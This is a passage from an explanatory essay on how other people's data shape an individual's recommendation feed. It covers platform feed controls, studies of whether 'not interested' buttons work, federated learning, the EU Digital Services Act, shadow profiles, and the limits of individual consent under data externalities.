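In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) measure durability, which they call "stability", separately from reach. They let one user change their own ratings in whatever way most alters another user's recommendations. With matrix factorization on a MovieLens dataset of 6,040 people, the other user's recommendations in most cases either hardly changed or changed almost completely. A near-complete change is a surprisingly large effect for one person's ratings, but this is a worst case in a small dataset, with a user who sets out to do damage, so it is weak evidence of how much feeds drift in ordinary use.

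A recurrent neural network, which processes a person's ratings as a sequence, was more stable than matrix factorization but gave users less power to reach items. Sharma and colleagues suggest that small changes to a dataset have little influence on large neural models. If so, other people's changes affect Ana's recommendations less, but so do her own.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a whole population of users who each try to steer the same algorithm. One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while working but listens for longer when a favourite singer comes on. The platform wants to maximize listening time, and at the start of a session it knows only how common each type of user is. Users of her type can get it to start with calm music only if

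λ / α ≥ m

where λ is their share of all users, 1/α is how long they listen to calm music on average, and m is the pull of everyone else's behaviour towards the singer. If m is larger, nothing they do changes what comes first.

She can still refuse the singer's songs until the platform works out what she wants, but she gives up music she would partly have enjoyed. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer's 8. Refusing is worthwhile only if she plans more than 10 / (10 − 8) = 5 steps ahead. A button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it were a small nuisance. If she listens to the singer for twice as long and pressing the button takes 1 from her total, the threshold falls to 3.5 steps. The model is simple, with two kinds of content and an algorithm that knows the strategy of every type of user, but it shows that the effort she needs depends partly on how many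 people share her taste.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, reach a similar result for collaborative filtering. If a minority's tastes differ enough from the mainstream's and the system learns only the strongest patterns in the ratings, it recommends popular items to the minority even when its members rate everything honestly. The researchers also surveyed 100 platform users, and 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what others see.

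### Is incomplete control a defect?

Nobody fully controls an environment they share with others. A woman may lose her favourite café because her neighbours stopped going there, but we would not usually say that they had violated her control over her street. The same reasoning may apply to a feed that other people's signals help shape.

This objection succeeds against a general demand for durability. For Ana's ratings to have the same effect forever, the service would have to stop learning from everyone else, and she would lose the good recommendations that pooling makes possible. Other listeners are also entitled to change their minds about C. Most people already have some influence over their recommendations, so influence is hardly at issue, but it is not worth much by itself, as the example of the viewer with a feed full of bread shows.

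Reach is a harder case. Unlike a street, which has the same shops for everyone, Ana's list is hers alone, so putting C at the top takes nothing away from other listeners. Curmei and colleagues' third number also shows that a recommender can predict accurately without putting C out of reach. Still, a short list can't hold everything, and Ana can search for C if she knows its name. She can reasonably ask for some way to get to C, though not necessarily through her ratings. But searching is little help with songs she has never heard of, which are the ones she needs recommendations for.

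The objection applies least to exclusion. The woman cannot close the betting shop on her street, but she can decide not to go in. In a feed, people see an item before they can turn it down, so they need a filter to avoid it. Ratings are a poor substitute because, if the music service eventually plays all four songs, a low rating only moves the ballad to the end. A filter applied after the ranking removes the ballad wherever other people's ratings have placed it, and nobody else has to change anything. Exclusion can therefore also be durable for a specific song or account.

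Excluding a whole subject is less reliable, because something has to determine which items belong to it, and large platforms usually use a model trained on other people's judgements. A person who has stopped gambling can block every betting account they know and still be shown a betting tip from an account they have never heard of.

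## What the controls offered by platforms change

Someone who has stopped gambling can block betting accounts and, on some platforms, delete betting from a list of their presumed interests, ask in writing for less of it, or switch to a feed of the accounts they follow. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, compared such controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. He identified nine common types, which varied widely between platforms, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026).

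The controls differ in what they act on, and this largely decides whether they limit other people's influence.

| What the control acts on | Examples | Effect on other people's influence |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own profile | Topic lists, written requests, "not interested", resets | Changes which pooled predictions matter, but leaves the pool as it was |
| The source or order of posts | Following-only feeds, chronological feeds | Removes strangers' posts or reactions, but leaves followed accounts' choices |
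| The pooling itself | Withdrawing data, or keeping a private copy of the model | Can stop other people's later behaviour from changing a person's predictions |

Most of the controls that platforms introduced in 2026 belong in the first row.

### Telling the feed what to show

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the reason for these tools in a June 2026 post, reproduced in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. He wrote that choosing whom to follow used to be a meaningful way to shape a feed, but as recommendations took over, "that tool quietly stopped working". Ranking systems group similar posts, but until recently they could describe those groups only in numbers. Language models can now give the groups names, such as "men's fashion", so people can see which ones the system associates with them and object.

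Instagram's version, Your Algorithm, started on Reels, its short-video feed, in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026. It shows a list of topics inferred from the person's activity, which they can add to or remove from. Facebook has a similar list, and since October 2026 it has also accepted requests in people's own words. Meta combines those requests with the signals it already has, as Trattner (2026) notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*

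On 10 November 2026 Meta's engineers published an account of how the Facebook tool works. When someone adds an interest, the system gives it extra weight for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. Suppose Ana, who still wants her cycling club's route maps, adds cycling to her list, and the system multiplies the scores of cycling posts by 1.5. (The numbers are invented.)

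| Post | Score before | Score with the extra weight | Score after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Argument about helmet laws | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Route map | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Her request moves cycling posts to the top, but the helmet argument benefits most. The extra weight applies equally to both cycling posts, so their order still depends on predictions the system learned partly from other people's replies. A written request for "route maps, no arguments about helmets" could separate them if the system can tell the two kinds of post apart.

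Once the extra weight ends, the old order returns unless Ana's behaviour in the meantime has changed the system's predictions. If she spends the period reading helmet arguments, her behaviour may even count against her request. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, thinks platforms have not made clear enough what happens when an instruction conflicts with later behaviour. In his view, if someone pauses a topic for a month, reading one related article should not end the pause.

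Threads, Meta's text-based network, limits how long a user's request changes their feed. In February 2026 it introduced Dear Algo, which lets people write a public post that begins with those words and says what they want to see more or less of. The request adjusts their feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). A private version, Your Algo, followed on 16 June. Its users can choose one, three or seven days, according to ChatAI's *Social Platforms Turn to AI-Powered Feed Customization*. The effect can outlast the request. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that engaging with many of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them.

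Dear Algo also lets people repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. This form of influence by other people is unusually transparent, because Ana can read what the other person asked for, decide whether she wants the same, and know where the change came from. She has none of this information when the system adjusts its predictions about her because people with similar histories stopped replying to maps.

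### What happens to a "not interested"

Platforms can also pool the preferences that users state. Meta (2022) explained that when Facebook introduced its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, it had far fewer clicks on them than likes, so engineers trained a model on those clicks to predict preferences. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar model that uses people's survey answers to predict how interested a given user would be in a given video. The system modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest.

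This can improve recommendations for people who never answer surveys, and it gives stated wishes some weight against clicks. But it means that Ana's feed depends on what other people say they want as well as on what they do. Even if she uses a button to express her own wish clearly, its effect may still depend on how the system has learned from everyone to interpret such wishes.

A reset removes more of the person's own record. Instagram's reset clears its recommendations, which then personalize again as the person uses the app. A reset can remove the influence of Ana's past activity, but at first the system has little information about her, so other people's data probably has relatively more influence. Deezer similarly relies on listeners of the same age and country when a newcomer has played nothing.

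### Do the buttons work?

People are poor judges of whether a control works. *The Illusion of Control*, which combined an interview study with an online one, found that control settings acted as placebos. Participants were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, even when the controls did nothing. When the feed did not behave as expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random. User satisfaction therefore can't replace measurements of what the feed shows people.

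The largest such measurement, reported in the Mozilla Foundation's *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a button to YouTube for rejecting recommended videos. The volunteers were randomly assigned to groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group, or nothing in the control group. The researchers then used a model to estimate how many later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

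| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The most effective option, which targets a channel, still let through more than half of what people were trying to avoid. Its target is also the easiest to define, because a channel is fixed, whereas YouTube has to guess what a person objected to when they choose "not interested". Someone who rejects a video of a football match may dislike football, the team or the commentator.

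Two years later, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) obtained a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They had each automated account watch many videos on a single topic to establish an interest in it, then repeatedly use one method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. On YouTube's homepage, "not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the recommendations on the topic on average.

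YouTube may have improved the button between the studies, but they also measured different things. The automated accounts had one interest, pressed the button repeatedly, and did nothing to contradict that feedback. Mozilla's volunteers had long viewing histories and kept watching whatever they liked. The 88% is probably closer to what a determined person can achieve, and the 11% to the effect of pressing the button occasionally.

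In the 2024 study, neither watching a topic nor rejecting it had much effect on the recommendations that YouTube displays next to a video. Those recommendations probably depend mostly on the video itself and on what other viewers watched next, so a button that works well on another page can have little effect there.

In a survey of 300 adult US users that accompanied the test, 44% did not know that the "not interested" button existed. Those who knew about it rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

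The newer tools still need tests of this kind. Moy wrote that "there is little understanding" of how platforms label content and how the controls change feeds. According to Trattner, TikTok makes clear in its official description of the topic controls that they do not eliminate a subject entirely. He proposes that auditors follow corrections over time to see whether an excluded topic comes back early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Such a test should also record what other users are doing, because a topic can return when the platform lets the request expire or when a surge of interest among other users outweighs it, and these two problems need different remedies.

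### Choosing whose posts to see

Topic controls have so far done little for people who want to see more from accounts they chose. When Engadget tried "posts from people I follow" in Instagram's tool for the main feed, the app returned no results, according to ProPakistani's *You Can Now Curate Your Instagram Algorithm Exactly As You Please* (2026). Engadget's own report, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026), mentions the limitation in its headline. Mosseri wrote that Instagram was working on requests for people, moods and types of content, but at the end of June, new tests of the tool still did not address some of users' biggest requests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*).

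Instagram offers a separate "Following" view. Switching to it limits other people's influence more than any topic list can, because it removes strangers' posts. Chronological order also stops strangers' reactions from determining which followed account appears first. The people Ana follows still choose what to post and repost, and she may have found some of them through the ranked feed, as happened on X.

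One drawback of chronological feeds is that they contained more untrustworthy content in the 2020 election experiments. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, add that people find it hard to discover anyone outside their network.

Their article introduces MySky, a feed on Bluesky that Renée DiResta and Jonathan Stray developed and that has more than 60,000 daily users. Its settings panel shows where the posts come from and lets each person change the proportions. One screenshot has these values:

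| Source of posts | Share |
|---|---|
| Accounts the person follows | 30% |
| Posts that those accounts liked | 20% |
| Authors and topics the person has liked | 25% |
| Posts popular across the network | 25% |

The shares add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others. With these settings, 45% of the candidates are included explicitly because other people reacted to them. Ana could set the two sliders for those candidates to zero and get candidates only from the accounts she follows and from authors and subjects she has liked. Few other controls reduce other people's influence so directly.

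MySky then scores the candidates by how constructive they are and how likely Ana is to engage with them, and she can change the balance between the two. Predictions of engagement usually draw on other people's behaviour, so the source sliders alone would not remove that influence from the order. But she can see and adjust both steps.

### Steering by behaviour

People who can't find a suitable button, or don't trust the one they find, can change what they click. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people do this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They built a music player and gave 750 participants different information about the algorithm and about how their actions would affect later recommendations.

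Participants who were told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. Their taste in music can't explain the difference, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random. Participants might have been trying to please the experimenters, but Cen and colleagues rejected this as the main explanation because of how participants responded to the different incentives.

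In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms too. Some ignored things they liked so that the platform would not show them too much of the same. This is a sensible way to steer one's own feed, and it may be the only way for people without better controls. But it takes constant attention, and they miss some of what they wanted to hear.

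When people adapt their behaviour to steer their own feeds, they also affect other people's, because the system uses that behaviour to predict what others want. Suppose 1,000 people with similar taste hear a song, and 800 of them like it. If everyone played the songs they liked and skipped the rest, the system would record a success rate of 80%. But if 200 of the 800 skip the song because they fear hearing nothing else for a week, the recorded rate falls to 60%. A song that only 70% of them like, but that nobody skips strategically, would then rank higher for a new listener with the same taste.

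The new listener gets a worse recommendation that nobody intended. The 200 people wanted to change their own playlists and probably didn't think about hers. The survey by Fedorova and colleagues found that some people do try to influence other people's feeds, but this effect can occur without that. If she then changes her own behaviour to correct the result, she adds another misleading signal to the pool.

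Platforms have a reason to care about this too. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Madry, 2023), an earlier theoretical paper, models a user and a platform as players in a repeated game. It finds that strategic behaviour can help the platform in the short term, because the user is in effect telling it what they want. But the resulting data describe how people behave under the current algorithm, so they mislead the platform about what would happen under a different one. A button for "I like this, but not more of it now" would reduce the need to pretend, provided the system did not treat it as dislike.

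### Leaving the pool

Opting out of pooling could mean that Ana stops contributing her signals to other people's recommendations, or that other people's signals stop affecting hers. The first changes her own feed very little, because one withdrawn rating among thousands barely moves a song's vector.

The second runs into a problem that is visible in the formula for matrix factorization. Training minimizes the prediction errors plus a penalty, λ, on the size of the numbers in the vectors. If the system learns from Ana's ratings alone, a song she has not rated produces no errors, so only the penalty applies to it:

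minimize λ‖q‖², which gives q = 0

The song's vector becomes all zeros, so its predicted score q·p is also zero. The same is true of every other song she hasn't rated, so they all tie and the system has no basis for recommending any of them. A feed that learned from her alone would need some other source of information, such as descriptions of the songs.

As a compromise, Ana could keep a copy of the item vectors that everyone's ratings have produced and stop updating it. Other people's ratings moved song C from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.4), where no rating of Ana's could make it her top recommendation. In her copy, C would stay at (0.6, 0.6), where her ratings could still make it her top recommendation. Her predictions would still depend on other people's past ratings but not on their future ones. However, her copy would have no vectors for songs released after she stopped updating it, and it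 would miss every later correction to the songs it does contain.

Engineers already have much of what such an arrangement requires. In federated learning, a person's data stays on their own device, and only proposed changes to the shared model leave it. Ammad-ud-din, Ivannikova and colleagues (2019) applied this to matrix factorization in *Federated Collaborative Filtering for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommendation System*. Each phone calculates its owner's user vector and the changes to the item vectors that would better fit the owner's ratings. A server adds up the changes from all the phones and sends back new item vectors. The researchers found no loss of accuracy compared with the ordinary version.

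That accuracy is unsurprising, because the method pools almost as much information as the ordinary one does. It keeps Ana's record hidden, but her recommendations still depend on other people's records. It also gives her a way to intervene, because her phone could stop sending changes, stop accepting new item vectors, or both.

Someone who leaves may also want to remove what they have already contributed. *Federated Unlearning for On-Device Recommendation* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that rolls back the shared model using a log of past changes, then recalibrates those changes without the departed user's contributions. This takes less work than retraining from the start.

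A person who accepts new item vectors without contributing to them still benefits from other people's signals. One person doing this causes no noticeable harm, but if many do it, everyone's predictions get worse. The loss would probably be greatest for people with unusual tastes. If five of an obscure artist's eleven listeners stop contributing, the other six lose almost half of the evidence about that artist.

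### Building the feed elsewhere

Another approach leaves the platform's model unchanged and adds a layer that the user controls between the platform and the screen. Bonsai, a system from Princeton, lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary language. It turns the description into a plan, finds sources, filters the posts and ranks them, and the person can inspect and change each step. The ranking starts from what the person asked for instead of what they will probably react to, so strangers' likes affect the order less.

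In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025) tested their system with 15 Bluesky users over several weeks. Participants discovered new content and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but this took more effort than they were used to, and they wanted to know more about how the system worked before they trusted it. The effort would probably put off many other users, since volunteers willing to spend weeks on their feeds are not typical.

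A software agent could take over some of that work. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose one in *iAgent*, describing it as a shield between the user and the recommender. The agent, which uses a language model, reads the person's instructions, remembers their individual feedback and reorders the platform's recommendations to match. One stated aim is to keep very active users from dominating what less active ones see. On four datasets, the version with individual memory improved ranking accuracy by an average of 16.6% over the best existing methods.

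In that test, giving the individual's instructions more weight did not reduce accuracy. But the researchers used stored records, in which the right answer was an item the person had chosen. An agent that rearranges a list also can't restore the route maps if the platform's retrieval step has dropped them because few people reply to them.

Outside tools can nevertheless change a real feed without the platform's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days. Participants' feelings towards the opposing party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale. However, the extension worked on X's website, and people usually can't alter a platform's phone app in this way.

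### The legal right to a feed without profiling

The European Union requires platforms to offer some of these choices. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires them to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, people must be able to choose and change the order directly. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that works without profiling. As Trattner points out, neither article gives users a general right to a full reset.

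Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organization, sued Meta over how it applied these rules. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but they were hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when people closed them or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025, less than four weeks before a national election, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in preliminary proceedings that this interfered with users' freedom to choose. It gave Meta two weeks to make the option directly accessible to Dutch users and keep it on once selected, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

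The ruling protected people's choice of feed only from being undone by the app's design. Changes in other people's behaviour had not undone that choice, and the ruling did not address what other people contribute to the chosen feed.

A list of the most popular videos in a country satisfies Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to offer a feed option that is not based on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their preferences, interests or behaviour. The list consists entirely of other people's reactions, but it does not evaluate the viewer. TikTok chose this option in 2023, when it announced that Europeans who turned personalization off would get popular videos from their area and from around the world in their For You feed.

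Turning personalization off is a real gain for someone who wants TikTok to stop studying them, and a list of popular videos may also be easier to understand than a personalized one. But if Ana turns it off because she feels strangers decide too much of what she sees, she gets a feed that depends entirely on strangers' signals. A chronological list of the accounts she follows would serve her better. Article 38 lets the platform offer either kind of feed.

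## Whether one person's consent can cover what others' data make possible

When Ana opened her account, she accepted terms that let the platform record her behaviour and personalize her feed. The people whose signals help decide what she sees accepted the same terms, each for themselves. Nobody asked Ana about their data, and nobody asked them about her feed. The case for thinking that her consent leaves something out has four steps:

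1. Consent governs only what the person who gives it can decide.
2. What a system infers about a person and shows them depends partly on other people's data.
3. The person cannot decide what other people disclose.
4. So the person's consent does not govern that part of what the system infers and shows.

The conclusion follows from the three premises. The premise about other people's data has the most evidence, and the premise about what consent governs is the easiest to dispute.

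### Consenting to what other people control

Taken literally, premise 1 is false. A patient consents to an operation without deciding how the surgeon will carry it out. An investor in a fund lets the managers choose the shares and accepts the gains or losses that follow. Ana could likewise consent to "a feed based on my behaviour and other people's" without knowing who those people are or what they will do.

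A more careful version of the premise is that people can permit only what is theirs to permit. A patient can agree to her own operation but not to her brother's. On this reading, Ana cannot permit the platform to record other people's behaviour. But the platform could ask her whether it may use their signals to make predictions about her and show her posts based on those predictions, since both concern her directly.

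The argument therefore shows only that Ana's decision about sharing her own data doesn't settle what the platform can infer about her. It leaves open whether she could consent to the inference itself, or refuse it. Ana could prevent a prediction that required her data by withholding that data, but if the platform can make the prediction from other people's data, her refusal works only if the platform respects it.

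The comparison with investors has limits too. An investor can learn the main risks in advance, and the fund's rules restrict what its managers may buy. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, doubt that companies can give comparable notice about data, because many uses emerge only after collection. They also describe a "transparency paradox", in which a privacy notice that is easy to understand leaves out details that matter, while one that includes them would confuse even experts. Investors put in only their own money, whereas Ana's data also help the platform make predictions about people who resemble her.

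Most people can understand the use of pooled signals to rank cycling posts well enough to accept or refuse it, so these differences matter little there. They matter more when a platform uses the same signals to infer something nobody had in mind when they signed up.

### What friends' posts reveal

Earlier sections gave evidence that other people's data affect recommendations. In one formula, for example, other people's ratings determine the item vectors used to make predictions for Ana. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, asked the more extreme question of how well anyone could predict a person from their friends' data alone.

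The researchers collected almost 31 million public posts from 927 Twitter users who wrote in English and from the 15 accounts each user mentioned most often, which they treated as the user's closest contacts. They then measured how much a user's own earlier posts reveal about the user's next word, and how much the contacts' earlier posts do.

They did this without building a program that makes predictions. Their method measures how far a text repeats earlier text. Suppose Ana writes "the ride starts at the bridge" and later "the ride starts at nine". From the beginning of the later sentence, the shortest run of words that she has not used before is the whole sentence, which is five words long. Long runs like this mean that she often repeats herself, so her next word is easier to predict. For a text of N words, the estimate of the average uncertainty about the next word is

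h = N log₂ N / ΣΛᵢ

where Λᵢ is the length of the shortest new run that starts at word i. The result, called the entropy rate, is in bits. To find out what friends reveal, the researchers looked for matching runs in the friends' earlier posts instead of the person's own, and adjusted the formula accordingly. When they combined several friends, they used the longest match in any friend's posts.

A typical user's own posts gave an entropy rate of about 6.6 bits, which is the uncertainty of choosing among about 97 (2^6.6) equally likely words, though users' vocabularies averaged about 5,000 words. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, converts the entropy rate into "predictability", the highest share of next words that any method could get right. Predictability from a user's own posts averaged about 53%.

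The posts of eight or nine contacts were enough to match that figure. Predictability rose more and more slowly as the researchers added contacts, so they estimated the limits it would approach with many more than 15.

| Earlier posts available | Estimated limit of predictability |
|---|---|
| Strangers' posts | 51.2% |
| Contacts' posts | 60.8% |
| Contacts' posts and the person's own | 64.0% |

Contacts alone provide about 95% of the attainable accuracy (60.8 divided by 64.0). Bagrow and colleagues conclude that a platform could in principle use friends' posts to profile someone who had deleted their account or never opened one.

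The figure for strangers suggests reading the 95% figure more cautiously. The researchers obtained it by swapping contacts between users at random and by replacing each contact's posts with random posts from the same hours. Much of what makes a person's next word predictable is therefore common English and the day's news. Above this baseline, contacts add 9.6 percentage points, and contacts and the person together add 12.8. By that rough calculation, contacts supply three quarters of the information specific to the person's circle.

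Even the baseline supports the claim that predictions about Ana depend on others' data, because it draws on strangers' posts. But guessing that her next word is "the" reveals nothing about her. The percentages are upper bounds on how accurately words can be predicted, and a working profile of her politics or taste in music could be much less accurate. The sample also excluded people with fewer than 50 or more than 500 followers, and anyone who had mentioned fewer than 15 other accounts. People who posted eight times a day were about 17% more predictable from a contact's posts than people who posted once a day, though the margin of error was nearly as large as the difference. People who post little may therefore be somewhat harder to profile through their friends.

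### Profiles of people who never joined

A shadow profile is a set of inferences about someone that a platform could draw from what other people share. Sarigöl, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, describe how a social network could build a full shadow profile of a person with no account. When users upload their contact lists, the network can see which email addresses don't belong to any account. If one of these addresses appears in many lists, the network can infer the person's age, gender or home town from what it knows about the lists' owners. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, found that such lists can also reveal which non-members know each other.

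Guesses about people who have no account are hard to check, so Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, reconstructed what Twitter could have known about its users before they joined. For each user, they considered only friends who had joined earlier and had used Twitter's phone app, taking app use as a sign that those friends had shared their contact lists. They then guessed that the user lived in the city where most of these friends lived.

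Location guesses based only on friends' data had a median error of 68.7 kilometres, compared with about 6,300 kilometres for guesses based on randomly chosen users. The guessed city was right 32% of the time. According to the researchers, methods that use a person's full information typically have errors of 28 to 57 kilometres, so the guesses from friends' data were fairly close to that. Predictions of what users would write in their profile descriptions were no better than chance overall, and succeeded only for people with more Twitter friends than average.

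A person's location is easy to predict from friends' data because friends often live near each other. But *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (Garcia, 2017) reports that data from members of the now-closed social network Friendster also predicted the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who had not yet joined. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists, and each change strengthened the other's effect.

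Garcia and colleagues stress that shadow profiles are possible, but that they have no evidence that Twitter builds them. Everyone they tested eventually joined, and people who never join may have fewer or different friends. A person without an account also has no feed, so the studies support the part of premise 2 about what a system can infer, but not the part about what it shows. Deezer's newcomers who played nothing on their first day are a better example of the second part, because their recommendations came almost entirely from strangers of the same age and country.

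### Why one refusal protects so little

Premise 3 is that a person cannot decide what others disclose. Ana can ask her friends not to upload their contact lists, and some may agree. But the people whose data reveal the most about her may not be her friends, or even people she could identify.

Barocas and Nissenbaum use the US retailer Target to show how a small number of people's disclosures can let a company infer the same thing about others. Some Target customers signed up for a baby shower registry, so Target knew they were pregnant. Analysts looked for purchases that set these women apart from other customers, then searched everyone else's purchases for the same pattern. A customer who never mentioned her pregnancy to Target could still end up on its list of women who were probably expecting.

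Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", since the few people who disclose something set the terms for the many who don't. The more closely the people who consent resemble the whole population, the less refusing protects anyone else. "Tyranny" may be too harsh a word for the women on the registry, who wanted gifts and probably didn't know what else their data would make possible. On a feed, by contrast, almost everyone usually contributes signals, and the few who hold back achieve little by refusing.

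In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021) distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the "horizontal" relations between that person and everyone who shares some relevant feature with them. Privacy law mostly regulates the vertical relation, but in her view much of data's value and harm comes from the horizontal ones.

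Viljoen's main example is partly hypothetical. Police photograph the tattoos of a prisoner, Adam, and a company uses the pictures to train software that recognizes signs of gang membership. The police later detain Ben because he has the same tattoo. If Adam had a right to refuse, he would probably use it, and Ben would benefit. Viljoen then changes the story so that Adam, who regrets his time in a gang, posts the pictures on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels them, hoping to help identify other members. Adam has now consented and the company is using his data as he intended, but the police still detain Ben, so giving Adam more control over his data would not help Ben.

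The stakes in a feed are usually far lower, but the relationship between the people is the same. The jazz listeners whose habits lead YouTube to recommend jazz to a tennis fan may each be happy with the terms they accepted, yet their agreement with YouTube doesn't include the tennis fan.

### When another person's disclosure makes refusal worthless

A data externality is an effect that one person's disclosure of data has on someone who took no part in the decision. Economists have studied how these externalities affect the price of data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from people who resemble each other, and measures how much the data reduce the platform's error in estimating something about each person.

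Suppose a platform wants to know how much Ana and a similar cyclist, Marc, would pay for a new bicycle. The two are so alike that either one's data would remove 90% of the platform's uncertainty about the other. Knowing everything about either of them is worth 1 to the platform. Marc would accept a complete loss of privacy for 0.5, while Ana values her privacy at 3. (The numbers are invented, but follow the logic of the model.)

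| Who shares their data | What the platform learns about Ana | Ana's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | 0 |
| Marc only | 90% | 2.7 |
| Both | 100% | 3 |

If Marc kept his data, Ana's refusal would save her the full 3, which is more than the platform would pay her. But Marc sells, because the platform can easily offer him more than 0.5. Ana has then already lost 2.7, and refusing would save her only 0.3, so she would accept any offer above that. Once she sells, Marc's refusal would save him only 0.05. The platform can therefore get both people's data for about 0.35, even though they lose 3.5 in total and it gains only 2.

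Ana accepts a low price because Marc has left her little to protect. People who give away their data for little in return may therefore still care about their privacy, although their behavior is commonly taken as evidence that they don't. In the model, the payment can be money or a service. Bergemann and two coauthors (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, likewise find that data costs less to acquire because one person's data helps predict others, and that an intermediary may capture the full value of the information when there are very many consumers.

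Such a sale can be efficient in the model. If Ana valued her privacy at 1 or less, the platform would gain at least as much as she and Marc lost together. The inefficiency is worst when people who care little about their privacy resemble people who care a great deal. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

Better information does not solve the problem either. In *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019) assume that consumers understand exactly what will happen to their data and must consent before a company collects any. The company can still collect more than would be best for everyone, because each person weighs the benefits and harms to themselves but not the effects on others. Asking people to opt in may change little if the company offers a discount to those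 who agree. Forbidding the discount helps, but the researchers find that a ban on collecting some types of data may also be necessary if the effects on others are strong enough.

These theoretical results show how informed consent can fail, but not how often it fails on real platforms, because the authors chose the sizes of the losses and the degree of resemblance. Some losses of privacy in a feed are also less clear than a higher price for a bicycle, since Ana may be glad that the platform can guess her taste in route maps from Marc's.

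### Being affected and being wronged

Ana's consent may not need to cover what others disclose, because people constantly affect each other while acting within their rights. A neighbour who sells his house cheaply may lower the value of the houses around it, but he hasn't wronged their owners. Similarly, other cyclists don't need Ana's permission to stop replying to route maps, even if the maps then drop out of her feed.

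A general right to veto other people's disclosures would also be intolerable. Nobody could talk about a hereditary illness without asking their relatives first. Choi and colleagues cite research finding that DNA tests from 2% of a population are enough to identify nearly everyone else in it. If each of them had a veto, hardly anyone could take a test.

This is a good defence of the individuals who share their data, but not necessarily of the company that combines it. The women on Target's registry did nothing wrong, but a customer might still reasonably object to the shop's decision to work out that she was pregnant. Similarly, suppose a man who has stopped gambling deletes his history, but a platform predicts from people like him that he is likely to bet again and shows him betting tips. He might reasonably object to the platform's choice to make that prediction and act on it, even though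 the people like him are not to blame.

Everyone's consent doesn't settle whether such a use is acceptable. Barocas and Nissenbaum compare data collection with medical research, where reviewers must be satisfied that a study's likely benefits justify its risks before researchers may ask anyone to take part. Consent is the last of several safeguards there, but they argue that in data protection it has often been the only one. They want to keep consent but not rely on it alone.

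On this view, most feed ranking would need little scrutiny. Whether a recipe appears above a route map is a small matter, and people can broadly understand the process. Predictions about health, addiction or sexual orientation would need more scrutiny, even if the platform made them from data that other people had freely given.

### Benefits for people who share little

Pooling can also benefit the people who contribute least. Deezer's inactive newcomers had given the service almost no data, but recommendations based on similar strangers' listening were probably better for them than a list of the most popular songs. If each newcomer had first needed to supply enough data for a good prediction, those who prefer to share little about themselves would have had the worst recommendations.

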